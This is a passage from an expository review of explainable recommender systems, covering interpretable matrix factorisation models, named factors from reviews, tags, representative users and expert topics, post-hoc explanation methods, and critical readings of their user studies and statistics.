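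### Three kinds of explanation

The model-based explanations were supposed to reflect the calculation. The language model was given a description of the factorisation and the weighted average, but was instructed not to mention the factorisation or the weights of the user types. It had to describe broad trends instead of linking the film to a single type, in at most two sentences that would "spark curiosity and interest". One participant read that *Jurassic Park* mixes epic action with deeper reflections on human ambition, a description of the film that would be just as true for someone with completely different shares.

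The model's readable structure could have supported explanations that show how a rating is calculated, but no participant read one. Suppose Ana is 60 percent Epic Enthusiast, that type gives *Braveheart* five stars, and her other types give it four on average. An explanation could tell her this and show that her predicted rating is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 4 = 4.6.

For the history-based explanations, the language model received the recommended film and the films the participant had rated at least four stars. For example, it compared *The Martian* to *Guardians of the Galaxy* and *Interstellar*. The combined explanations had to use both the types and the history, still in no more than two sentences. One recommended *Django Unchained* for its action and drama and likened it to three other films, including *The Silence of the Lambs*.

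### What the participants thought

All participants rated each recommended film on a five-point scale. Those who saw an explanation also rated how far they agreed with seven statements about it. The median answer was 4 in every group for every question, so participants generally liked both the films and the explanations.

The researchers compared the groups with the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the answers together and checks whether some groups tend to rank higher. The p-value is the probability of differences at least as large as those observed if the groups did not really differ. When the p-value was below 0.05, the researchers compared the groups in pairs.

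| Question | p-value | Pairs that differed |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the film | 0.643 | None |
| I understand why I got this film | 0.041 | History above model (0.037) |
| I understand broadly how the system works | 0.027 | History above model (0.044) |
| I can make an informed decision | 0.001 | Combined below model (0.008) and history (0.004) |
| I can tell whether I would like the film | 0.008 | Combined below history (0.006) |
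| I am more likely to watch it | 0.208 | None |
| I trust the system more | 0.078 | None |
| I am satisfied with the explanation | 0.001 | Combined below model (0.001) and history (0.018) |

The explanations made no detectable difference to how much people liked the films. The history-based texts did better than the model-based ones on both questions about transparency, even though BSSMF doesn't recommend a film because it resembles another film. The combined texts did worst on satisfaction.

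All these differences were small. Manderlier and colleagues measured them with Cliff's delta, which compares a random answer a from one group with a random answer b from another:

$$\delta = P(a > b) - P(a < b)$$

It is 1 if every answer in the first group is higher than every answer in the second, and 0 if neither group tends to be higher. Every significant difference was in the range that statisticians call negligible or small.

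The transparency result is also fragile. The researchers tested seven statements, and a standard correction for multiple tests would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.007. Only the results for informed decisions and satisfaction would remain significant. Each person also answered every question three times, once per film. If the tests treated those answers as independent, as the paper implies, the true p-values are higher than those in the table.

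The comments help to explain the scores. Some readers of the model-based texts found them more interesting than the synopsis, but many complained that they were vague and could have applied to any film or user. Readers of the history-based texts liked seeing familiar titles, but the texts drew on only ten ratings, so the same titles recurred. Several people in the combined group could not see how the films were related, perhaps because the texts squeezed two explanations into two sentences.

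### What the result does and doesn't support

Readers may have preferred specific explanations, so the result does not show that people prefer a familiar story to the truth. One text mentioned something specific about the reader and the other did not, and the model-based texts had lost nearly everything that made them true accounts of the calculation. A fair test of the readable structure would show that structure to people.

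The history-based texts were partly right, since a participant's ratings determine their shares. To see how one rating affects a prediction, we can delete it and recalculate the shares with the types held fixed. For example, suppose two types rate *Interstellar* 5 and 2, *Gone Girl* 2 and 4, and *The Martian* 5 and 3. A user who gave the first two films 5 and 3 has best-fitting shares of about 0.85 and 0.15, which gives *The Martian* a predicted rating of 4.7. Without the *Interstellar* rating, the shares become equal and the prediction falls to 4.0. "We recommend *The Martian* partly because you gave *Interstellar* five stars" would then be faithful to the model, and in a form familiar to users. The films in the study's texts were chosen by theme, without this calculation.

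No group received recommendations from an opaque model, so the study can't show whether a readable model leads to better explanations than a post-hoc method. A language model could have written the same history-based texts for any recommender.

Manderlier and colleagues also take the high ratings in the group without explanations as a sign that interpretable models can recommend well. That conclusion also needs a comparison, because all the films came from a list of 100 popular ones, and a random selection from that list might have done nearly as well. Many participants had probably already seen some of the films, and two sentences of praise were unlikely to change their minds about those.

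### Whether people can recognise what a factor means

The five names depend on the factors being coherent. Researchers have tested coherence more directly with the intrusion test, in which people look for the item that doesn't belong, but they have mostly applied it to words.

Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell (2012), in *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding*, ran the comparison that is missing for films. They factorised the same word co-occurrence data in two ways. One was singular value decomposition, which allows any values, and the other required the words' entries to be nonnegative and used an L1 penalty to make them sparse. For each factor, they took the five words with the highest entries and added an intruder, a word with a low entry. Three online workers looked at each set, and the majority answer counted.

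With 300 factors, the workers found the intruder 92 percent of the time in the constrained model and 46 percent in the unconstrained one. A random guess would be right one time in six. The top words of one constrained factor were "bathroom", "closet", "attic", "balcony" and "toilet", and the intruder was "quickly". In the unconstrained model, the list of top words for the factor on which "pear" had its largest entry began with "action", "records" and "government".

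This is strong evidence that the constraints help, although it doesn't separate the effect of nonnegativity from that of sparsity. The test also used only the positive end of each unconstrained factor, and the negative end might have been more coherent. Both models reached similar accuracy on tests of word meaning, but the constrained one needed at least 1,000 factors and the unconstrained one only 200 to 300. The constrained model was most readable at 300 factors, which was too few for it to match the unconstrained model's accuracy.

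*SPINE* (2017) also found in a crowdsourced intrusion test that sparse, nonnegative word vectors were easier to interpret than the dense vectors they came from. The earlier caution about obscure films applies to these word tests too.

*Modeling Dynamic User Interests* (2021) comes closer to recommendation. The model learned factors from the headlines that *Boston Globe* website readers clicked on, with each reader's interests summing to one. Five workers searched for intruders in versions with 10, 30, 50 and 100 factors and generally found them. However, each factor was a point in a ready-made space of word vectors, described by the words nearest to it. Nearby words in such a space tend to have related meanings anyway, so the test may have measured the word vectors more than the readers' interests. The study had no unconstrained model for comparison.

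For films, the best evidence is still Kunkel and colleagues' guessing game. When asked whether they understood why the films appeared together, players answered only 2.74 out of 5 on average. Some of the descriptions they agreed on had little to do with the factor. One was "dog", apparently because some of the film posters showed dogs.

These tests measure whether a factor has a recognisable meaning, but not whether a particular name captures it. *Word Equations* (2020) repeated the intrusion test with the factor's label as a hint, and people found the intruder more often (p = 0.040). The same method could test the names of user types. If "Dark Explorer" is a good name, people who see it should be better at picking out the film that this type dislikes.

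Asking people whether a name fits is a weaker test. In *Understanding Internal Representations of Recommendation Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), three experts rated machine-written labels for units in opaque recommenders 3.89 out of 4 on average. But they judged only labels that the labelling system was highly confident in, and they saw each label next to the items, which makes it easy to find a connection.

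### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

An explanation is faithful if it matches the calculation that produced the recommendation, and convincing if people accept it. Readers don't see the calculation, so they can judge only whether the explanation is convincing. Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, show how much these two qualities can differ.

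Their film recommender searched a network of users, films, actors, genres and other facts, and its reason for a recommendation was the path it followed. One path led from a user who had watched *Interstellar* to the genre "drama film", and from there to *Dark Water*. A language model then wrote the explanations. Some prompts contained the path, some contained only the user's viewing history, and some contained neither. When the prompt contained neither, the language model invented a history or a favourite genre.

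The researchers showed explanations of five kinds to 216 people, who answered six rating questions on topics such as transparency, satisfaction and persuasiveness. The table gives the average over all six questions, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Information in the prompt | Average rating |
|---|---|
| No path or history; written for a lay reader, with transparency as the goal | 3.63 |
| History; written for a lay reader, with transparency as the goal | 3.57 |
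| History; written for a lay reader | 3.49 |
| History only | 3.49 |
| The recommender's actual path | 3.12 |

The explanations that could not have been factual did best, and the ones built from the real path did worst. This result is more worrying than the one from Mons, because here the faithful texts did contain the reason. But they were also the shortest, at about 28 words, and people generally preferred longer texts. The participants also judged explanations written for other users, so they were less likely to notice an invented preference than someone reading about their own preferences.

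The real reasons may also have been poor. "You watched *Interstellar*, which is a drama, and *Dark Water* is a drama" accurately describes the path above, but a reader would be right to find it unconvincing. A faithful explanation can get low ratings because it correctly shows that the recommendation is weak.

Vague texts do badly even when they aren't explaining a calculation. In an experiment with 759 people, Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha, in *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs*, compared generic explanations of film recommendations with explanations that used the person's history. The history-based ones made people more inclined to watch the film. This fits the Mons result and suggests that the problem with the model-based texts was more likely their wording than their link to the model.

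*Interpretable Recommendations and Parameter-Grounded LLM Explanations with Multi-Graph Attention*, by Leng, Liu and Ruiz, comes closest to comparing the two approaches directly, in an experiment with 1,363 people. Their restaurant recommender is a neural network, but it produces weights for the similar restaurants and the features that most influenced a recommendation. A language model turns these weights into text. The experiment compared this text with one based on SHAP, a post-hoc method that estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Participants rated the recommendation from 1 to 7 on behalf of a close friend.

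| Statement | No explanation | SHAP text | Text from the model's own weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The restaurant matches my friend's interests | 4.77 | 4.83 | 5.82 |
| My friend would understand the basis for it | – | 5.64 | 5.83 |
| It would increase my friend's trust | – | 4.73 | 5.35 |
| It would persuade my friend to go | – | 4.55 | 5.23 |

The text based on the model's own weights did better on every measure, though the difference on understanding could be due to chance (p = 0.097). So a faithful explanation can be convincing. Leng and colleagues conclude that designers should include the evidence a model uses in its explanation.

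The wording of one example weakens that conclusion. Before seeing the recommendation, participants read that their friend had liked two restaurants with chicken wings, bike parking and a casual atmosphere, suitable for lunch or dinner. The text from the model's weights then listed the same things as reasons to like the new restaurant and ended with an encouragement to try it. The SHAP text mentioned free WiFi, parking and a lively bar. People may have preferred the first text because it repeated what they had just learned about their friend. They could check that, but they couldn't check either text against the recommender.

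Automatic checks of faithfulness can miss the same problem. *HELM* (2026), a framework for evaluating recommenders built on language models, defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects the reason for the recommendation. However, its automatic check compares the explanation with the item's listed properties. An explanation that calls *The Martian* a space adventure would pass even if that had nothing to do with the recommendation. Silva (2025) used a stricter test, which checked whether the same parts of the input influenced both the recommendation and the explanation. The explanations that four language models gave for their own film, song and book recommendations often failed this test.

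Most user studies also don't test whether people understand the explanations. *The FacT* (2019), which explains latent factors with rules about item features, did better than two rival methods when online workers were asked, "Do you have any idea about how we make recommendations for you?" But people could also answer yes after reading an invented explanation. A study of BSSMF could easily test understanding by showing people their shares and the types' ratings for a new film, then asking them to predict the score.

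## Factors tied to named features, tags or real users

In the Mons study, a language model named the user types only after training, so the names had no influence on what the model learned. Other designs take the names from outside the ratings and build them into the model. A factor might be linked to features that customers mention in reviews, to film tags, to a real user or to a school topic. The name then affects the factor's values, although those values can still fail to match what the name describes.

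### Features from reviews

In the Explicit Factor Model, the factor names come from customer reviews. Yongfeng Zhang and colleagues introduced the model in *Explicit factor models for explainable recommendation based on phrase-level sentiment analysis* (2014), and Zhang's doctoral thesis, *Explainable Recommendation* (2017), describes it in full.

A separate program first reads the reviews and picks out product features and opinions about them. From a review that says a phone looks nice but its battery life is a bit short, it extracts a positive opinion of the phone's looks and a negative one of its battery life. The program has to consider context, because "high" is praise for service quality but a complaint about prices.

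The results fill two tables, one for how much user u cares about feature f and one for how good item i is on that feature:

$$x_{uf} = 1 + 4\Big(\frac{2}{1+e^{-t}} - 1\Big), \qquad y_{if} = 1 + \frac{4}{1+e^{-ns}}$$

Here t is the number of times the user has mentioned the feature, n is the number of times reviews of the item mention it, and s is the average opinion in those mentions, from −1 to 1. Both scores run from 1 to 5, with 0 for a feature that nobody has mentioned. A user who has mentioned batteries once gets an attention score of 2.8, and one who has mentioned them three times gets 4.6.

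The quality score depends on how many reviewers mention a feature as well as how much they like it, so a feature that divides opinion can score higher than one that everybody likes. A phone's battery scores 4.8 if three reviewers mention it and all like it, but 5.0 if 100 mention it and 55 like it while 45 dislike it.

The model splits each user vector into a named part $p^N_u$ and a hidden part $p^H_u$, and each item vector into $q^N_i$ and $q^H_i$. Each feature also gets a vector $v_f$. The predicted rating is

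$$\hat r_{ui} = p^N_u \cdot q^N_i + p^H_u \cdot q^H_i$$

and training solves

$$\min_{\text{all entries} \ge 0} \sum_{u,i} (r_{ui} - \hat r_{ui})^2 + \lambda_x \sum_{u,f} (x_{uf} - p^N_u \cdot v_f)^2 + \lambda_y \sum_{i,f} (y_{if} - q^N_i \cdot v_f)^2$$

plus the usual penalty on large values. The named parts appear in more than one term, so a user's named part has to help predict ratings and also match the features that the user writes about. The hidden parts only have to help with the ratings.

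A named factor has to combine several features, because the program found 96 features in the Yelp reviews and the model predicted ratings best with 35 named factors. A person can interpret the estimated attention, $p^N_u \cdot v_f$, and the estimated quality, $q^N_i \cdot v_f$, but not an individual factor.

### How much the hidden factors contribute

Zhang tested the model on Yelp and on Dianping, a Chinese site for reviewing restaurants and other local businesses. With 100 factors, the model had its lowest RMSE when 35 were named on Yelp (1.212) and 50 on Dianping (0.922). With about 30 to 80 named factors, it had a lower error than three ordinary factorisations and a model that links factors to topics in the reviews. Naming more of them made the predictions worse. Zhang concludes that the extracted features don't cover everything people consider, so the model needs some hidden factors.

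These are counts of factors, though, and a few factors can supply most of a score. Zhang doesn't report what share of a typical predicted rating comes from the hidden part.

For recommendation lists, the hidden part matters less, because the system doesn't rank items by predicted rating alone. It takes the k features that the user cares about most, $C_u$, and calculates

$$\text{score}_{ui} = 0.85 \times \frac{1}{5k} \sum_{f \in C_u} \hat x_{uf}\, \hat y_{if} \;+\; 0.15 \times \hat r_{ui}$$

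where $\hat x_{uf}$ and $\hat y_{if}$ are the estimated attention and quality. The hidden factors enter only through the predicted rating, which has a weight of 15 percent.

Suppose Ana's two main features are battery life and screen, with attention scores of 5 and 3. A phone scores 4 for its battery life and 4.5 for its screen, and its predicted rating is 4, of which 2.4 comes from hidden factors. The feature term is (5 × 4 + 3 × 4.5)/10 = 3.35, and the ranking score is 0.85 × 3.35 + 0.15 × 4 = 3.45. The hidden factors contribute 0.15 × 2.4 = 0.36 to the ranking score, which is about 10 percent of it, compared with 60 percent of the predicted rating.

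A weight of 0.85 gave the best results, but Zhang found that changing it made little difference. The rankings therefore don't clearly show how much of the accuracy comes from the named features.

To test the rankings, Zhang hid the last five businesses reviewed by each Yelp user who had written enough reviews. The model performed best at k = 45, where its NDCG was 12.3 percent higher than the strongest competitor's, a factorisation trained with Bayesian personalised ranking. The competitor did not use the reviews, so the extra data may explain some of the gain. The advantage disappeared above about 70 features.

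Using 45 features helps even though few people weigh that many things when they choose a restaurant. This is partly because many of the features are synonyms. The 15 most common on Yelp cover only seven ideas; "price" and "cost", for example, count as separate features.

### A reason to buy and a reason not to

The system fills in a template: "You might be interested in [feature], on which this product performs well." It can also advise against a product, with a message that the product performs poorly on the feature.

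For a positive recommendation, the system names the one of the user's k main features with the highest estimated quality. In the example, that is the screen, at 4.5, although the battery contributes more to the score (20, against 13.5 for the screen, before scaling). The explanation is true of the phone but leaves out the main reason for its rank. With k = 45, the system could name the user's 45th most important feature. Choosing the feature with the largest product of attention and quality would be just as easy and more faithful.

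Zhang tested the explanations on people shopping for electronics on JD.com, a large Chinese retailer, through an add-on for the Sogou web browser. Each shopper had written at least ten reviews. The analysis included only the times a shopper moved the mouse over a product that was recommended to all three groups.

| Reason shown | Times viewed | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature, with a word cloud of opinions | 15,933 | 691 | 4.34% |
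| "Other people also viewed" | 11,483 | 370 | 3.22% |
| None | 17,265 | 552 | 3.20% |

The feature explanations raised the click rate by about a third, and both differences are statistically significant (p = 0.033 and 0.041). The stock phrase made almost no difference. However, the word cloud also showed shoppers what reviewers had liked and disliked, and that information, rather than the personal reason, may have caused the gain.

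In another test, the add-on showed a verdict on the product the shopper was already looking at. Only one of the two groups saw a reason for the verdict. The table shows how often people put the product in their basket.

| Verdict | With a reason | Without a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Advised against | 2.5% | 16.4% |

Zhang takes this as evidence that the reasons are persuasive, and they seem to be. But the right-hand column shows a worrying result. Without a reason, shoppers chose the products the system advised against more than four times as often as the ones it recommended. Perhaps the two sets of products differed in some other way, such as price. Otherwise, the system predicted poorly what these people wanted, and its explanations put them off products they would have bought. The test didn't check whether shoppers were later happy with their decisions.

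### Tags that users can adjust

Reviews link named features to both users and items, but *Interactive Recommending with Tag-Enhanced Matrix Factorization (TagMF)* (Loepp, Donkers and colleagues, 2019) showed that tags for the items alone can be enough. It used the MovieLens Tag Genome, which scores about 10,000 films from 0 to 1 for their relevance to each of about 1,100 tags, such as "dark comedy" or "time travel".

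Let $a_i$ be film i's list of tag scores. TagMF doesn't learn a separate vector for each film. It learns a table Θ, with one row per tag and one column per factor, and calculates the film's vector as $q_i = \Theta^\top a_i$. The objective is otherwise the usual one:

$$\min_{P,\,\Theta} \sum_{(u,i)\in\kappa} \big(r_{ui} - p_u \cdot \Theta^\top a_i\big)^2 + \lambda \Big(\sum_u \lVert p_u \rVert^2 + \lVert \Theta \rVert^2\Big)$$

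Two films with the same tag scores always get the same predicted rating, so the model can't learn that people prefer one of them for a reason the tags don't cover.

The factors may be positive or negative, and each still combines many tags. In a model with 20 tags, two of the five most important factors were strongly linked to "fantasy". One was negatively linked to "action", with *The Wizard of Oz* as a typical film, and the other was positively linked to "action", with *Star Wars* as a typical film. Those two are easy to describe. It is harder to describe another factor, whose strongest link was a negative one to "time travel" and whose typical films were *Natural Born Killers*, *Brazil* and *Beetlejuice*.

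A reader can avoid the factors altogether, because the score can be rearranged:

$$p_u \cdot (\Theta^\top a_i) = (\Theta p_u) \cdot a_i$$

The list $\Theta p_u$ has one weight for each tag, and the predicted rating is found by multiplying each weight by the film's score for that tag and adding the results. Rotating or rescaling the factors changes neither the weights nor the sum. An exact explanation could therefore list the tags that added most to a film's rating.

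Loepp and colleagues instead show users a cloud of the tags that best describe their tastes. Their method treats the user as if they were a film and looks for a vector of tag scores $a_u$ that satisfies $\Theta^\top a_u = p_u$. There are normally more tags than factors, so many vectors fit, and the method takes the shortest. Even users who have never tagged anything get a tag profile this way.

The cloud can misrepresent what drives the predictions. Suppose there are two factors, and the tag "action" has entries of 2 and 0 on them, while "surreal" has entries of 0 and 0.5. A user with the vector (1, 1) has cloud scores of 0.5 for "action" and 2 for "surreal". But the weights in the predicted rating are 2 for "action" and 0.5 for "surreal", so the cloud would emphasise the tag that matters less. Loepp and colleagues say they have not yet tested whether people understand the cloud.

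The tag profile also gives people a way to change their recommendations. Each user can choose tags and set a slider for each from 0 to 1. With $w_u$ for the slider settings, the new score is

$$\tilde r_{ui} = (a_u + \pi\, w_u) \cdot \Theta\Theta^\top a_i$$

The system chooses π so that sliders at their maximum carry as much weight as the whole existing profile. The resulting score is no longer a predicted rating, but the list updates immediately and the long-term profile stays unchanged. In an ordinary factorisation, users could get the same effect only by rating more films.

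Each tag's slider also affects films with related tags, because the matrix $\Theta\Theta^\top$ links tags with similar factor entries. If "action" has the entries (1, 0) and "sci-fi" has (0.8, 0.6), raising the "sci-fi" slider also favours action films, with 0.8 times the effect it has on sci-fi films. This can bring in films that suit the user but lack the exact tag. It could also frustrate someone who wants science fiction without the action.

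New users can start by choosing a few tags instead of rating films. Users can also ask for a film similar to the one displayed but with a change, such as "less dark". For *Apocalypse Now*, the system might suggest *Saving Private Ryan*, or *M\*A\*S\*H* to someone who usually prefers comedies.

### Whether the tags or the model helped

TagMF had a slightly lower RMSE than ordinary factorisation in most tests on samples of MovieLens 20M, and in all tests with at least 50 tags. The ordinary model got worse with longer training, a sign that it was fitting noise, and a stronger penalty might have removed the difference. Loepp and colleagues expect TagMF's advantage to grow with more data, but it seems just as likely to shrink, because tags add less information when each film has plenty of ratings, and TagMF still can't distinguish films with the same tag scores.

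In their first user study, 46 people, mostly students, tried three versions of a film recommender. One used ordinary factorisation and ten ratings from the participant. The other two used TagMF with sliders. One of these started from the same ten ratings and the other from three tags the participant chose. The table shows average answers on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Ordinary, from ratings | TagMF, from ratings | TagMF, from tags |
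|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the recommendations | 3.16 | 3.31 | 3.65 |
| Satisfaction with the chosen film | 4.00 | 4.10 | 4.35 |
| Understanding of the recommendations | 3.20 | 3.41 | 3.73 |

TagMF did significantly better than the ordinary model on all three questions when it started from tags, but on none of them when it started from ratings. In a further analysis of the first recommendations, before anyone had used the sliders, the choice of algorithm had no significant effect, but whether people had chosen tags or rated films did. This makes sense, because someone who has just picked "action" and "sci-fi" will understand a list of science-fiction action films without being told anything about the model.

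The evidence on control is mixed. Participants preferred the version with tags and sliders (3.76 against 2.83), but they thought no better of the recommendations after adjusting them, and their satisfaction with the film they chose fell from 4.28 to 4.02 across the three versions. Loepp and colleagues suggest that the system removed films once people had rated them, so some favourites dropped out of the list. The study doesn't show that the sliders improved the recommendations, though people may value control even without better results.

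A second study, with 54 people, compared TagMF, which also learns from ratings, with a system that used tags alone. Both let people ask for changes such as "less dark". People rated the quality of TagMF's recommendations higher, both when looking for a film for themselves (4.20 against 3.67) and when looking for one for a horror fan watching with a nine-year-old (4.02 against 3.26). They found the two systems about equally easy to understand.

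### Real people as factors

The user types in BSSMF are imaginary. *What about Interpreting Features in Matrix Factorization-based Recommender Systems as Users?* (Aleksandrova, Boyer and colleagues, 2014) proposed linking each factor to a real user, called a representative user. This method doesn't need reviews, tags or experts.

The method starts with ordinary nonnegative factorisation and has no objective of its own. It scales every user vector to length one and, for each factor, finds the user whose vector is closest to having that factor and nothing else. It then sets that user's other entries to exactly zero and restores the original length. If $c_k$ is the length for the representative of factor k, that person's predicted rating of item i is $c_k q_{ik}$. Everyone else's predictions can then be written in terms of the representatives' predicted ratings, $\hat r_{(k)i}$:

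$$\hat r_{ui} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{p_{uk}}{c_k}\, \hat r_{(k)i}$$

The nonnegative factorisation of the invented table already had this form, with Dan and Ben as the representatives, so a recommender could explain that it predicts Ana will like Film 4 mainly because Dan likes it. A public service would need Dan's permission to give that explanation, or would have to describe him without naming him.

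On MovieLens 100K, accuracy fell by an average of 0.05 percent with 10 factors. In the worst of 30 runs with 20 factors, the RMSE rose by 6.64 percent. Aleksandrova and colleagues call these losses slight, but the method changes only the vectors of the 10 or 20 representatives and not the item vectors, so predictions for the other users, about 98 or 99 percent, do not change.

The whole loss therefore falls on the representatives. If they had rated a typical number of films, an overall loss of 0.05 percent would mean a loss of roughly 5 percent for them, and in the worst run the predictions for them would be very poor. Each factor is supposed to describe its representative, so calling a factor "Dan" is misleading if the model can no longer predict Dan's ratings. The error for the representatives alone would be a better measure, but the paper doesn't report it.

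The researchers describe a further step, retraining the item vectors around the representatives, but they didn't carry it out. They also left open whether the chosen users represent others. They propose testing this by asking the representatives to rate new films and using those ratings to predict everyone else's. If that worked, a service could recommend a new film after collecting only 10 or 20 ratings.

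### Topics assigned by experts

In education, experts often know in advance which skill a question tests. Chen, D'hondt and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Expert Knowledge in Matrix Factorization*, used this knowledge to decide which factors each question may use. Their data came from an international mathematics test taken by ten-year-olds in Flanders, with 4,645 students, 60 questions and seven topics, such as geometry and measurement. Students are the users, questions are the items, and a rating is 1 for a correct or partly correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

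The objective is the ordinary squared error with a penalty on large values. Each $q_{ik}$ stays at zero throughout training unless the experts assigned question i to topic k. Factor 3 can then be labelled "geometry" because only geometry questions can have nonzero values for it.

One student answered an equations question and a geometry question correctly but got two measurement questions wrong. The model gave this student scores of 0.91 for equations, 0.65 for geometry and 0.13 for measurement. A teacher could read these scores directly, and a learning system could use them to recommend measurement exercises.

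The constrained model's mean squared error on hidden answers was 0.262, against 0.208 for the unconstrained model, a loss of accuracy that Chen and colleagues describe as slight. The error is 26 percent higher, or 12 percent higher when measured as RMSE. It is also higher than the error from predicting 0.5 for every answer, which is exactly 0.25 because every answer is 0 or 1.

The form of the constraint probably explains this. Each question has only one topic, so the dot product reduces to a single term, $p_{uk}\, q_{ik}$. The model is effectively seven separate models, and a student's answers about fractions can't help predict their answers about geometry. Each student answered only about eight of the 60 questions, and the researchers hid a fifth of the answers for testing, which leaves about six answers per student to estimate seven scores.

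Many students must therefore have had no training answers on some topics. Under the published update rule, their scores on those topics would start as random numbers between 0 and 1 and shrink by only about 13 percent with the settings used. A teacher could not tell these scores from ones based on real answers.

A general ability factor shared by all the questions would probably help, much as the hidden factors helped the Explicit Factor Model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that fixing entries at zero may be too strict and could be relaxed. They also note that they assumed equally difficult questions with one skill each in the test, and that experts' labels can be biased or incomplete. They suggest comparing results from different sets of labels.

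### Missing names and names that don't fit

Names from outside the ratings are available only where someone has supplied them. Almost half of the Yelp users in Zhang's data had written just one review, which is little evidence of what they care about. The feature-extraction program on Rutgers University's code page comes only in Chinese and English versions. MovieLens 20M has about 27,000 films, but Loepp and colleagues could use only the 10,370 with tag scores. Those films account for 99 percent of the ratings, so the missing ones are mostly obscure films, which people might need the most help finding. Other sources of names can fill some gaps. For example, *How to make latent factors interpretable by feeding Factorization machines* (2019) uses knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts about items.

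Language models could do some of this work, for instance by extracting features from reviews in more languages or suggesting which skills a question tests. That would make names easier to produce, but a factor trained with a name might still not measure what the name describes.

A score tied to a named feature may still measure something else. The Explicit Factor Model counts how often people mention a feature, but someone who often complains about noise in restaurants may care about noise or may live in a noisy area. The zeros set by experts ensure that only questions about measurement affect a student's measurement score, but a student with a low score may have struggled to read the questions. Checking this requires other evidence, such as a separate reading test.

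The names may also be right in general but wrong for a particular item. *Explainable Recommendation* (2018), a survey by Zhang and Xu Chen, points out that models of this kind give each user one fixed set of preferences, but someone may care about battery life in a phone and not in a laptop that stays on a desk. The survey describes a later model, the Attention-driven Factor Model, that adjusts the user's attention to each feature for every item. This should make individual explanations more accurate, but the user no longer has a single profile to inspect and correct.

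## Explaining an unconstrained model after training

Almost every method so far changes the recommender itself. A company whose ordinary factorisation already works well may prefer to keep it and use a separate method to explain its recommendations. *Adherence and Constancy in LIME-RS Explanations for Recommendation* (2021) gives the main argument for this approach, which is that a method that doesn't touch the model's internal workings can't make it less accurate. The paper also warns that a system built to justify its recommendations may distort them, since its purpose is no longer only to find what people like. Shmaryahu, Shani and Shapira, in *Post-hoc Explanations for Complex Model Recommendations using Simple Methods*, add that a company can explain recommendations afterwards even when it can't reveal its model.

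The drawback is that the explanation may not match the model. *The FacT* argues that nobody knows how closely such approximate explanations match the factor model they describe.

### Rudin's objection and the replies

Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case against explaining opaque models in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019). If an explanation matched a model's calculation completely, nobody would need the original model. An explanation that is simpler than the model must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90 percent of the time, it is wrong the other 10 percent, and a reader can't tell which cases those are.

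Rudin also disputes that opaque models are usually more accurate. She argues that when the data have meaningful features, a carefully built readable model often does about as well. Ratings don't come with such features, so this doesn't automatically apply to recommenders. The results in earlier sections support her only partly. BNMF, for example, predicted ratings as well as the unconstrained models but ranked films less well. She is also mainly concerned with decisions such as bail and medical treatment, where a wrong explanation does far more harm than it would for a film recommendation.

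One reply is that explaining a single recommendation doesn't require a copy of the whole model. An engineer can check the explanation "You would not have got this film without your rating of *Alien*" by removing the rating and running the model again. The explanation can be completely accurate without covering any other recommendation.

A second reply is that exact explanations exist. Rewriting a trained model into nonnegative factors, as described earlier, preserves every ranking. But the rewritten model is hardly easier to read than the original, so this example supports Rudin's argument more than it refutes it.

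Shmaryahu and colleagues, by contrast, think an explanation can help someone decide whether to watch a film even if it isn't the reason the system recommended it. That is reasonable for a viewer, as long as nobody presents the explanation as the actual reason for the recommendation. But such an explanation is no use to an engineer looking for a fault or an auditor looking for bias.

### A readable copy of a factor model

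The shadow model that Datta and colleagues built, which estimates a film's latent factors from known facts about it, is the kind of copy Rudin criticises. The facts come from the film database IMDb and from a machine-readable version of TV Tropes, a website that catalogues plot devices. With $f_k(a_i)$ for the estimate of factor k from film i's facts, and the user vectors unchanged, the copy's score is

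$$\tilde r_{ui} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{uk}\, f_k(a_i)$$

The method measures how much a fact matters by replacing it with a value drawn at random from the other films and averaging the change in the score. Suppose Ana's vector is (2, 1), and the estimated factors are (1.5, 1) for a science-fiction film and (0.5, 1.5) for the same film in any other genre. Her scores are then 4 and 2.5. If 20 percent of films are science fiction, the average score after a random replacement is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.8, so the genre's influence is 4 − 2.8 = 1.2 stars. Because all the other facts stay fixed, the method can test combinations that no real film has, such as a children's cartoon with the keywords of a slasher film.

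On MovieLens 20M, decision trees estimated the original model's factors and ratings more closely than linear formulas did. Using more factors brought the linear formulas' factor estimates closer to the original's but moved their rating estimates further away. Datta and colleagues suspect that the formulas have a consistent bias, which adds up over the factors. The closest copy used trees up to five levels deep to imitate a 50-factor model. The paper plots the errors but gives no exact figures. The researchers left out films with little or no information, which probably made the match look better than it would be for a full catalogue.

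They did give figures for a test with simulated users whose preferences they knew. They scored the explanations from 0 to 1 by how closely the explanations matched those preferences. For comparison, they also scored them against partly and fully random preferences.

| Simulated data | True preferences | Partly random | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 types of user, 15 features | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0 |
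| 8 types of user, 40 features, 8 factors | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.0002 |
| 10 types of user, wide choice of features | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0 |

The explanations identified the true preferences fairly well in the simplest case, but in the hardest they matched them only slightly better than partly random explanations did. The method recovered the preferences perfectly from a factor model built by hand to contain them exactly. The poor match may therefore come from the trained recommender as well as from the copy. If the recommender failed to learn some of the preferences, a faithful explanation would leave them out.

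Datta and colleagues acknowledge that the shadow model is more complex than the original. Its inputs have names, but its 50 decision trees are hard to follow, so the researchers also need the influence measure.

### Rules that agree with the model

Georgina Peake and Jun Wang (2018) mined association rules from the output of a factor model instead of trying to interpret its factors. Shops use association rule mining to find products that sell together. *Explainable Recommendation* describes how the rules become explanations. If the model recommends Y to someone who has watched X, and a rule leads from X to Y, the system can say, "Because you watched X, we recommend Y."

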